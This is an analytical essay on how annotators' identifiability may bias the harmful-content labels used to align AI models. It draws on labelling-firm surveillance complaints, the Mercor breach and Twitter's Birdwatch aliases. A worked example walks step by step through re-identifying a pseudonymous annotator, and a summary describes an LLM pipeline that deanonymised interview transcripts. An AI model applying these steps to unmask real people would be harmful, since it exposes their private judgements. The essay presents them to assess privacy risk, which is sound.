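# Annotator anonymity and the quality of harmful-content labels for AI alignment

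## What harmful-content labels are for and what it means to be anonymous

An annotator is anyone, paid or unpaid, who labels, rates, compares or flags an AI model's outputs. For example, an annotator might mark a chatbot's answer about a religious minority as hateful, or pick the safer of two answers to a question about drugs. Developers use these judgements to train and test models. Much of the material is unpleasant and some of it is politically loaded, and a judgement about it can reveal something about the person who made it. Annotators may therefore behave differently when somebody could find out who they are, which could make the labels better or worse.

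### From a judgement to a model

Developers usually use human judgements to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Annotators rank a model's possible outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. Where several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, and finally adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly, but they depend on the same human judgements.

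Most of those judgements are choices between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up a complete labelled pair. A harm comparison has the same structure, but the two answers might be a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions.

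To turn many such pairs into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training finds the scores r that make the recorded choices most likely. The gap between the two scores is about 2.2 if people pick A nine times in ten, and zero if they split evenly. The formula has no term for the annotator and uses every label as given. The reward model then scores outputs that no human saw, after training on what *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls a comparatively small amount of human feedback. An error that many annotators share can therefore spread well beyond the items they labelled.

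Developers also collect ratings of single outputs. For *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people through Prolific, an online research marketplace, to look at about 50 AI-generated images each. The annotators used five-point scales to answer "How harmful do you find this?" and to guess how harmful other people would find it. They consistently rated the harm to others higher than the harm to themselves, so whose view a label records depends partly on the wording of the question. Annotators could also leave written comments, though a third never did.

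Flags from ordinary users are another source of labels. The best-documented ones come from social platforms, where users or algorithms report content and the platform reviews it against a set of rules, as *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes. Sites rely on their users because moderators cannot find all the abuse themselves. *Implicit Crowdsourcing for Identifying Abusive Behavior in Online Social Networks* (2020) lists truthful reporting among the difficulties of crowdsourcing this work. Unlike hired annotators, users who flag content choose what to judge. A missing flag is hard to interpret because a user may have seen nothing wrong, or may have seen something wrong and preferred not to get involved.

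### Anonymous to whom

We distinguish four degrees of anonymity. An annotator is *named* if the people receiving the labels know who gave them. For example, in *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a project on how online texts advocate for or attack people and topics, the researchers hired four part-time annotators through a staffing agency for eight weeks and held group sessions with them to go through difficult examples. Labels are *confidential* if the collector knows who gave them and promises not to tell anyone else. They are *pseudonymous* if they carry a lasting code or alias in place of a name. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing the influence of annotators' biases on a model, needs such codes because it estimates a bias for each person, and the paper recommends treating both the codes and the estimates as personal data. Labels are *unlinkable* if nobody can tell whether two of them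 came from the same person, as with ballots in a box. Unlinkable labels are enough for the Bradley–Terry calculation, but not for checking one person's work over time.

All four terms are relative to an audience, meaning anyone who could learn who gave the label, such as an employer, a client, fellow workers, the public, a government, or an offended party. The same annotator can be anonymous to one of these audiences and fully identified to another.

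Meta's Community Alignment dataset shows that annotators can be anonymous to a dataset's users but less anonymous to the people who manage and check their work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The instructions asked for "Personal Opinion Only" and warned annotators not to consider what the company might value. They also asked annotators to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details, so that nobody could trace the data to an individual. To someone who downloads the dataset, the annotators are presumably no more than codes. But a commercial labelling vendor had hired them at rates that depended on their country and education, and such vendors often run their own identity checks. Internal auditors and the vendor's managers read samples of the annotators'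 written reasons, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. An annotator with an unpopular opinion about religion therefore had little to fear from the dataset's readers, but may still have worried about the auditors.

Annotators can also become less anonymous after the work is over. In Community Alignment, 44% of the annotations come with a written explanation, which can help identify the person who wrote it. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), publicly available AI models can identify an anonymous author from a single text using only a prompt, though an annotator who has never published anything is probably harder to identify than a known writer. *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a study that asked annotators to reflect on their own social position, warns that background details can reveal sensitive traits in combination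 even when names are removed. But annotators' behaviour depends on what they believe about their audience while labelling, and they may be wrong, either because they trust a promise of anonymity that will not hold or because they fear a manager who never looks at their labels.

### What counts as a good label

Whether labels get worse when annotators can be identified depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can play, and each implies a different standard of quality.

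In the first, which Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI largely took this approach with InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels when choosing whom to hire. A good label here agrees with the policy, and the designers can overrule any label they dislike.

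Annotators can also supply evidence of something the designers do not already know. This may be a fact about the world, such as whether a medication dose is correct, in which case a good label is an accurate one. It may also be a fact about a community, such as whether its members find an expression offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this category because the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret those two words as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. The company also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks made the evidence less independent.

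The remaining role is authority, in which annotators' judgements count because of who the annotators are. They are a random or representative group, something like a "mini-legislature", to whom the developer has handed part of the decision. Neither an answer key nor agreement between annotators is a suitable test of their labels, since there may be no single standard for them to agree on. A label is faulty if it fails to express the annotator's own view. This third standard, faithfulness, also applies when a developer polls a representative pool to learn what a community finds offensive. The poll is worthless if the members of the pool are guessing at the pollster's opinion.

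A label can faithfully reflect an annotator's view only if the annotator has one, and sometimes they do not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In the paper's own analysis of feedback data, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Anonymity cannot make labels more faithful when annotators have no opinion to report. Consistency checks, in turn, can miss annotators who shade every answer towards what the employer likes, because their answers will look consistent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and the noise that varies from one session to the next. Steady self-censorship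 would look like a stable tendency, and no one could distinguish it from a sincere one using the labels alone.

Suppose a company's policy classes a joke about a religion as hateful, but an annotator finds it harmless. If the company checks labels under her name, she will probably mark the joke hateful. Her label then agrees with the policy but is less faithful to her own judgment. If she is given a question about a drug dose under the same supervision, she may look up the answer, which would make her label more accurate.

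*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) gives a hint of this trade-off. Its annotators of toxic content met weekly to discuss examples, and their agreement scores were on average 0.248 higher than those of crowd workers who worked from a template without such discussions. This is weak evidence about identifiability, because the weekly group also received much more training. The paper also cautions that an annotator's alignment with the others does not reflect the actual quality of the annotations. The higher score is good news for a designer who wants a policy applied uniformly, but one who wants to know what people think has to ask whether the meetings clarified the annotators' views or replaced them.

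Instructions often don't specify the annotator's role. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that annotators reading this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. An identifiable annotator probably chooses the standard that whoever is watching would prefer, though this is a guess.

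### Who answers, what they say, how carefully they work

Identifiability could change labels by changing who is willing to give them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, explain that selection bias arises when the tendency to take part is correlated with the tendency to give a particular label. That condition looks easy to meet for judgements of harm. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements on AI harm, found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits helped predict their ratings, as did features of the prompt. For instance, political affiliation was related to how people rated prompts involving harm to children. If fear of exposure drives one group away, the labels shift even if everyone who stays is honest and diligent.

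People also avoid this work for reasons unrelated to being identified, so we can't infer anything about anonymity from low turnout alone. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that contractors on Google's internal labelling platform could opt out of rating toxic text, and some did. *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) reports finding at most 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, willing to rate its 1,000 comments.

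The other two effects, on candour and effort, would occur among those who do take part, during the response process that Eckman and colleagues describe. A person understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, forms an answer and fits it to the options given. At the last step, they may be less candid and edit a true answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. At any step, they may put in less effort and settle for an adequate answer, which survey researchers call satisficing.

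These failures affect a reward model in different ways. For example, suppose 60% of annotators privately judge answer A safer than answer B, which gives A a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

| What happens | Share choosing A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers candidly and carefully | 60% | 0.41 |
| A quarter of all annotators answer at random | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| A third of those who favour A decline the work | 50% | 0 |
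| A quarter of those who favour A choose B to please the audience | 45% | −0.20 |

Carelessness of this kind makes the ranking less precise, whereas a loss of candour in one direction can reverse it. Collecting more labels under the same conditions then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Being identifiable might also make the same people both more careful and less candid, so a single comparison of named and anonymous labels could show no difference even if both effects were present.

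### The missing experiment

The obvious test would be to randomly assign people who label harmful model outputs to conditions that differ only in who can identify them. As of December 2026, no such experiment appears to have been published.

The closest study is *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), in which 104 Prolific annotators each labelled ten ambiguous, possibly hateful posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before labelling, one group read a short scenario, discussed it with a chatbot that drew out their own experience, and received a written summary of what they had said. This group labelled 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5% in the control group, and agreed less with one another. Munir and colleagues concede that the rise in harm ratings might partly reflect participants guessing the study's purpose, although they take the greater spread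 of answers as evidence against that. The experiment varied how much people reflected on their lives, not how identifiable they were, but it suggests that judgements of borderline material change with the conditions under which people make them.

Most of the behavioural evidence on identifiability has to come from related activities: surveys, paid crowd work, the flagging of posts, and crowdsourced fact-checking, in which volunteers assess other people's claims. Surveys have the longest record, and at least one survey finding also holds for labelling. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Annotators applied more labels of both kinds when asked about the two on separate screens than when asked on one screen, much as survey research would predict. Models trained on the separate-screen labels also performed better.

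Findings about anonymity in surveys apply only imperfectly to labelling. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas a label is usually a judgement about something else, so it exposes the annotator only indirectly. Anonymity would therefore tend to affect labels less than answers to questions about, say, drug use, although RLHF feedback often asks for personal opinion and is closer to a survey than most labelling is. Pay would tend to increase the effect, because an annotator may label hundreds of items for a company that can stop giving them work, while a survey respondent answers once and leaves.

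Flagging is closer in content to labelling, since flaggers also decide whether something is harmful. But a flagged post's author may be a neighbour or colleague and may retaliate, whereas a chatbot's answer has no such author to offend. Fact-checkers also face a real opponent, often a partisan one, and they mainly judge whether a claim is true, so their work is a better guide to accuracy than to candour about harm.

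## How annotators are identified

Someone can trace a harm label to the annotator who gave it either by checking the records of the company that hired them or by studying a dataset that a developer has published. Company records show for certain who the annotator was, but only people with access can check them. Anyone can download a published dataset, but they can usually only guess who the annotator was, and the accuracy of that guess depends heavily on what the annotator wrote.

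### What labelling companies collect

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. Some of it comes from Outlier, a website that pays freelancers to write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Scale may collect freelancers' names, addresses, phone numbers, emails, and details of their education and experience when they register. It sometimes also asks for a driving licence, a social security number or another official document. At sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter", Scale and a verification firm, Persona, may record images, video or audio of freelancers and measure their faces. They can keep the measurements for up to two years after the person last uses the service. Scale's sites also log IP addresses and device identifiers.

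The company collects annotators' opinions of chatbot outputs under a separate category, "User Content", which includes commentary, questions and feedback about tasks and AI models. These opinions can still be linked to identity records through the annotator's account. An identity check ties a face and a document to the account, and a company that pays by the task has to know which account did which task. Anyone who can see both the identity and task records can therefore trace a label to an account, and the account to a photograph of the annotator's ID.

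The same policy allows Scale to give customers an annotator's name, location, education and work history, either to match people to projects or to show that it has verified annotators' identities. Customers may also receive what the annotator wrote for their tasks. Scale may share some personal information with law enforcement, advertising networks and any future buyer of the company. The policy only covers what Scale may share, so we can't tell from it how often a developer actually learns which person called its model's answer hateful, and this may happen rarely.

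Labelling companies have a reason to check annotators' identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including a social media post that offered accounts and guaranteed earnings next to a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. If someone in another country buys a Dutch annotator's account, a developer who paid for Dutch opinions about a joke gets someone else's opinions instead. Identity checks therefore protect coverage, meaning which people and viewpoints the labels represent. A company that didn't know who its annotators were would need another way to keep impostors out.

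Companies also monitor annotators while they work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises an Outlier notice of 19 August 2026 about projects with screen monitoring. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other tabs, notifications and private material. Scale deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. The tool doesn't record the webcam, the microphone or typing that isn't visible on screen. If the software detects a violation, Scale may suspend the account or withhold pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Annotators who refuse monitoring can't do paid sessions on that project, but they can still work on unmonitored projects.

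A finished dataset usually contains only the final label. A picture taken partway through the task could show a label the annotator chose first and later changed.

### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It worked with DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labour, the French association Intérêt à Agir and the security researchers of Reversing.Works. Each complaint concerns one Outlier worker, whose name noyb removed before publishing it. Two complaints were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) that Scale has no main office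 in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead and the workers complained in their own countries.

Most of the attention has gone to the tracking. noyb alleges that Outlier's pages carry tools linked to TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and other services, and that these tools pass on IP addresses, identifiers and details of the page a worker has open. According to the complaints, which Reuters saw and Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises, up to 19 trackers record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file is enough to rebuild a video of a whole work session. noyb also considers the face checks invasive and alleges that Outlier repeats them without explanation. Four workers asked Scale for the data it held about them and, by noyb's account, never got an answer.

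Rijo reports that Scale told The Register the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. The next day, according to Popular AI's summary, Scale argued in a response to Reuters that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, keep clients' material confidential and ensure that people are paid correctly. It also said that contributors turn on the screen recorder themselves, and that it doesn't sell their personal data or train customers' models on it. No regulator had ruled on any of the complaints by early November.

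The two sides mainly dispute the extent and legality of the trackers and face checks, since Outlier's own privacy policy of March 2026 mentions cookies, pixel tags, Persona's checks and the sharing of personal information with advertising networks. The keystroke allegation doesn't contradict the monitoring notice, because the notice covers Scale's screen-recording tool and the allegation concerns separate trackers on the web pages. Scale's defence is weaker on consent. Its public answer stresses that workers agree, but Popular AI points out that the monitoring notice relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR rather than consent. This legal ground requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people affected.

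How much this exposes a person's labels depends on which allegation is true. A tracker that reports only the open page might reveal that a person reviews sexual or violent material, while a replay of the session would also reveal how they judged it. noyb's lawyer asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on. Meta owns 49% of Scale, buys data from it and runs Facebook, so an annotator could reasonably wonder whether those roles stay separate.

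### The Mercor breach

Security breaches can also expose annotators' identities. Mercor, a start-up whose customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. On 2 April 2026 it confirmed a breach to Nolan, who reported it in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (2026). The breach came through LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect their applications to AI services. A group named TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials from the systems that installed it. Developers found and removed the code within hours, but people download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

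Mercor (2026) gave its fuller account on 25 June, after outside investigators had finished their work. In its notice, as quoted in Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, the company put the number of experts at nearly five million and said that "only a very limited subset had sensitive information affected". It reported no evidence of fraudulent use and considered the effect on customers' data limited, because many customers work on their own platforms.

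Other accounts describe a much larger theft, but Mercor has not confirmed them. Lapsus$, a gang that extorts companies with stolen data, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a lawsuit that lists about 211 gigabytes of candidate records with social security numbers, 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These add up to just over four terabytes, but the complaint draws on public reporting, so its figures may come from the hackers' own inventory and shouldn't count as confirmation.

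The plaintiffs also disagree with Mercor about who is to blame, though not necessarily about how many people were affected. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports a suit on behalf of more than 40,000 people, which accuses the company of failing to encrypt sensitive data or restrict access to it. Forty thousand is less than 1% of five million, so it could also be the "very limited subset". According to Teiss, other plaintiffs allege that before the theft Mercor monitored contractors, shared their data with clients and trained AI systems on interview recordings without properly telling them. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), mentions automated proctoring and software that takes screenshots. Mercor calls the allegations speculative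 and says it complies with the law. Meta stopped working with the company after a security review.

Nobody has shown that the thieves obtained harm labels together with the names of the people who gave them. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that some customers' datasets may have leaked too. If those datasets carried the same contractor numbers as the identity files, anyone holding both could match labels to names. If the customers kept the labels on their own systems, as Mercor indicates many did, a thief would have an annotator's ID and interview but not their labels. Keeping names and labels in different organisations is a fairly ordinary precaution that would matter a lot here, though it fails if someone breaks into both.

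### From a published row to a person

Developers who release their labels normally leave out names. What they often include is a code for each annotator, a few demographic fields and sometimes a written reason. Suppose a developer publishes the work of 1,200 annotators from one country, and the file contains these invented rows:

| Code | Age | Region | Religion | Item | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
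| A17 | 25–34 | North | None | Joke about priests | Harmless | "Silly, not cruel" |
| A22 | 55–64 | North | Sikh | Advice on insulin | Harmful | "I ran a diabetes clinic and this dose could kill" |
| A22 | 55–64 | North | Sikh | Joke about the governing party | Harmless | "They had it coming" |
| A31 | 55–64 | North | Christian | Advice on insulin | Harmless | "Matches the leaflet" |
| A45 | 55–64 | North | Sikh | Joke about priests | Harmful | "Disrespectful" |

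Someone who wants to know who A22 is could go about it like this:

1. **Narrow the pool with the demographic fields.** Six age bands, eight regions and seven religions make 336 combinations, so the average combination has between three and four annotators. People are not spread evenly, though. Dozens of young annotators with no religion may share a combination, while only A22 and A45 are Sikhs aged 55 to 64 in the North.
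2. **Separate the remaining candidates with the written reasons.** A22 ran a diabetes clinic. Nothing suggests that A45 did.
3. **Look for a match outside the dataset.** A hospital's web page about the retirement of its clinic's head, or a profile on a professional network, supplies a name.
4. **Follow the code.** The name now belongs to every row marked A22, including the one about the governing party.

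She would probably most like to keep that last row private. Nothing written in it identifies her, but she revealed her identity by being conscientious about insulin.

Removing the codes would only partly protect annotators. Without them, an outsider couldn't be sure whether the clinic's head or the other Sikh annotator had judged the political joke. But if the clinic's head were the only Sikh annotator, the demographic fields would serve the same purpose as a code. The developer could also merge age bands, drop the religion field, or add random noise to published results, though the noise would make the results less accurate.

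An annotator who is the only match in a dataset may still have other matches in the country. If three retired Sikh clinic heads live in the North, a stranger has a one-in-three chance of picking the annotator. A former colleague who knows that she does annotation work has much better odds and may not need her written reasons. Someone can also learn her label without finding her row. If both Sikh annotators called the same joke harmless, anyone who knows that she is one of the two knows her label.

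### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Something close to the invented case has happened to real people, though they were interviewees, not annotators. In December 2025, after removing some identifying details, Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify participants among the 125 scientists, who had been asked to describe a recent research project.

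Li used one language model to read all the transcripts and mark those that discussed published work. For each marked transcript, a second model searched the web for publications that fitted the description, and rated every candidate from "very low" to "very high" confidence with reasons for and against. Li repeated the search until it produced no new candidates in the top category, then compared the top candidates with the transcripts by hand. The paper describes this method only in outline to avoid helping imitators.

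The first step left 24 transcripts. Seven received a "very high" match, and Li accepted six, which is a quarter of the attempts and about 5% of the scientists. The project in the seventh case was probably still under review, although the search had found earlier papers by much the same group of authors. Not all six matches identify a single person. Some were to theses, which have only one author, but a match to a paper with several authors leaves several candidates. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. A version that used ordinary chatbots with web search, and no programming, worked about as well.

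Li notified Anthropic within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It regarded the removal of details as a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard. It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

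We can't apply the 5% figure to annotators. A scientist describing a project at length gives far more to search for than someone who writes one line about a rude joke, and most crowd workers have published nothing that a search could find. Annotators recruited for their expertise are more exposed, because doctors and lawyers tend to have public profiles and are hired to write things that only a doctor or lawyer would know. Several of the scientists revealed little in any single answer, but their answers to follow-up questions added up until the project was recognisable. A lasting annotator code creates a similar risk, because it links fifty short reasons that can then be read together as one long description of their author.

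### Recognising someone by how they explain a label

An annotator who mentions no personal facts may still have recognisable habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for these habits because they wanted models that could imitate particular annotators. In their main dataset, four annotators judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Simple counts were enough to reveal habits. One annotator wrote the longest explanations on average, and another used "I" and words like "might" most often.

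Telling the four apart from a single explanation proved hard, mostly because people who explain the same item end up discussing the same things. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to subtract the item. They used a language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With q for the vector of the item and r for that of the label and explanation, both scaled to length one, they computed

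s = r − (r · q) q

and rescaled the result. The term (r · q) q is the part of the response that points in the same direction as the item. What is left should contain more of the annotator and less of the subject, though the authors don't regard the separation as perfect. They trained classifiers on 250 items and tested them on 250 others.

| What the classifier received | How often it picked the right annotator |
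|---|---|
| Nothing (a random guess among four) | 25% |
| One response with the item included | 41.9% |
| Counts of stylistic features in one explanation | 50.2% |
| One response with the item subtracted | 57.3% |
| The average of 50 such responses | 96.4% |

Averaging works because the topics vary between items and cancel out, while each annotator's habits remain. The same pattern was stronger in a second dataset, in which four annotators scored how similar two sentences were in meaning.

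The 96.4% figure depends on knowing that all 50 of the averaged responses came from one person. In a published dataset, the annotator code usually provides this information. Without it, an outsider has to classify explanations one at a time, and the classifier got more than 40% of those wrong even with only four people to choose from. Removing codes therefore protects annotators from this kind of recognition better than it protects the clinic head in the invented table, who wrote down something that was true of almost nobody else.

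A classifier like this can match an explanation only to an annotator's number, not a name, because it learned from explanations already labelled with those numbers. If a developer gives its annotators new codes for every project, someone with plenty of explanations from two projects might still work out that A22 in one is B90 in the other. To find a name, they would need writing by the same person under that name, such as a blog or forum posts, and they would have to search among thousands of people instead of four. Nobody knows how quickly accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows to that size. Chen and colleagues also didn't study harm labels. An explanation of why a slur hurts is likely to be more personal than an explanation of why one sentence follows from another, so I expect harm labels to be easier to attribute, but this is untested.

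### Guessing race and gender from a survey

Removing the demographic columns from a dataset does not remove all the demographic information. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used a dataset in which each annotator had rated 20 sentences for toxicity and answered a short survey. The survey asked, for example, which forums and social media they preferred, whether they had seen toxic content and thought it a problem, and whether technology affects people's lives. From the survey answers alone, a model predicted annotators' race correctly 47% of the time and their gender 63% of the time. For some other traits it did little better than chance.

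Jaggi and colleagues call this a potential privacy issue and suggest that researchers look for survey questions that help to predict ratings without revealing who people are. The risk to any one person is small, at least from this survey. Suppose that half the annotators are women and that the model is equally reliable for men and women. A true gender column would halve the pool of candidates, which is one bit of information. A guess that is right 63% of the time provides

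1 + 0.63 log₂ 0.63 + 0.37 log₂ 0.37 ≈ 0.05 bits

so it would take around twenty independent guesses of that quality to narrow the pool as much as the column would. The result for race is harder to translate, because it depends on the number of categories and on how common the largest one is.

In the same experiment, information about an annotator also helped to predict their ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the best model's average error was 0.75 points when it was given only the text, and 0.61 when it was also given the annotator's demographics, survey answers and earlier ratings. Someone who has identified an annotator can therefore make a somewhat better guess at their opinion of sentences they never rated. Such a guess can do harm even when it is wrong.

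### What annotators believe

These risks can change labels only if annotators know about or suspect them. Participants in the Anthropic interviews may have misplaced their trust. The script for the general workforce assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and Li argues that participants could reasonably have taken this to mean anonymity. Some of the scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. If they spoke freely because they felt safe, the interviews produced more candid data, and the participants carry the risk. An AI developer could get honest harm labels in the same way, by promising more anonymity than it provides, until the annotators found out.

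The effect of monitoring on Outlier's labels depends on whether workers notice it. They can't miss a face scan or a prompt to share their screen, but the web trackers, if they work as noyb alleges, are much easier to miss. A tracker that workers didn't know about in September 2026 cannot have changed the labels they gave that month, though the news coverage in October could have changed later ones. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) said the case was about how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers. That number is noyb's figure for the size of the platform, and as Popular AI cautions, it doesn't establish how many people were monitored. A worker who reads the headline may still feel watched, even on projects with no monitoring. The same applies to Mercor, where the breach affected a small share of the experts but all of them could read about it.

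*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers in general understand and resist surveillance on the job, cites earlier research in which workers took steps to protect themselves from their employers' oversight. An annotator might close private tabs before starting work, which would not affect the data. But an annotator might also refuse projects about politics or religion, or choose the label that seems least likely to cause trouble, and either of these would affect the data.

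Annotators who have had their faces scanned know that the company knows who they are, but not whether anyone there reads individual labels. One annotator might therefore worry that a project manager will see their answers, while another with an identical contract worries about a future data leak. A researcher who compares "anonymous" with "identified" annotators would need to ask them who they thought could see their answers.

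## Who takes part when they can be identified

Annotators who fear being identified may decline to give labels, which skews the results if they tend to share a religion, a sexuality or a political view. Volunteers who flag or fact-check posts often say they want anonymity, but their responses to gaining or losing it are mixed.

### Twitter's switch to aliases

In January 2021, Twitter (now X) began testing Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in which volunteers wrote notes on tweets they considered misleading and rated one another's notes. At first, notes showed their writers' Twitter usernames. On 22 November 2021 Twitter replaced these with aliases, and contributors had one chance to choose theirs from five random options, according to Popular Science's *Twitter's fledgling misinformation tool is adding aliases*. Some contributors had already been hard to identify because a username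 isn't always a real name. But a username led to a person's tweets and followers, and an angry reader could use it to reply to them. Twitter presumably still knew which alias belonged to whom.

Twitter said that contributors to its Birdwatch pilot had "overwhelmingly voiced a preference" for aliases and that women and Black contributors felt this most strongly, as quoted in The Verge's *Twitter introduces aliases for contributors to its Birdwatch moderation program* (2021). This is the most direct sign that being identifiable matters more to some groups than to others, but the evidence is thin because it is a company's summary of its own pilot and includes no figures. Everyone in the pilot had also joined when notes still showed usernames, so the people who most minded being identified had probably stayed away.

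Shan, Wattal and Thatcher (2022), in *How Does Anonymizing Crowdsourced Users' Identity Affect Fact-checking on Social Media Platforms?*, used the switch as a natural experiment. Their method, regression discontinuity, compares the period just before a sudden change with the period just after it. In its simplest form, a researcher fits the equation

y = a + b·t + τ·D + c·t·D

where y is the number of notes on a given day (or their average quality), t is the number of days since the switch, and D is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards. The terms b and c allow for one trend before the switch and a different one after it, and τ is the sudden jump. Suppose that the number of notes had been growing by one a day and stood at 100 on the eve of the switch. The trend alone would predict 101 the next day. If the line through the later days started at 115 instead, τ would be 14.

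The method works because contributors didn't choose the date. The people writing notes on 23 November were much like those writing on 21 November, so a gradual change in contributors or the news is unlikely to explain a jump between the two dates.

Shan and colleagues found that contributions improved in quality but did not increase in quantity. Borwankar, Zheng and Kannan (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Policies in Crowd-based Misinformation Monitoring Program*, applied the same method to the same switch. They found that participants produced content more often, and that the content became more neutral and less negative, but that fact-checking activity didn't change. The rise in content is hard to reconcile with Shan and colleagues' result unless the two teams counted different things, but neither team found that hiding usernames led to more fact-checking.

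People strongly wanted aliases but didn't contribute more once they had them, perhaps because Twitter changed something else on the same day. Engadget's *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program* (2021) describes new public profile pages that listed each contributor's past notes with their ratings. Twitter added these pages so that aliases would not come "at the expense of accountability". The jump on that date therefore reflects both changes. Aliases may have encouraged some people to write while the profile pages discouraged others, and the visible ratings may have improved the notes more than the hidden names did.

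A flat total can also hide a change in who contributes. If women wrote twenty more notes a day and men twenty fewer, τ would be zero. A comparison by gender and race would be a better measure of coverage than the total, given who wanted aliases most. The method is also poor at detecting people who had never joined because of the usernames, since they would have had to hear about the aliases, sign up and start writing within the short period it compares.

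Shan (2024), in *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, a dissertation with a later version of the study, reports that quality rose significantly more among contributors with longer experience. This suggests that the same people wrote better notes, not that the aliases attracted better people. But aliases hid experienced contributors least well, because Twitter moved their old notes under the new aliases, and anyone who remembered one of those notes could work out whose alias it was. Twitter offered to delete past contributions for people who worried about this. If the least hidden contributors improved most, anonymity may not have been the main cause of the improvement.

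The same research project included online experiments on why anonymity affects people's intentions to fact-check. *How Does Anonymizing Users' Identity Affect Fact-checking Contribution on Social Media Platforms?*, another version of the study, lists four perceptions that help explain the effect: the sense that others are present, the risk of retaliation, confidence in one's ability to check facts, and responsibility for doing so. The dissertation lists all of these except the risk of retaliation, so the role of fear is the least settled. Anonymity might well reduce both the risk of retaliation and the sense of responsibility, and the two effects could cancel out. The effect of anonymity also varied by news category, so an average over all topics could miss people avoiding a few of them.

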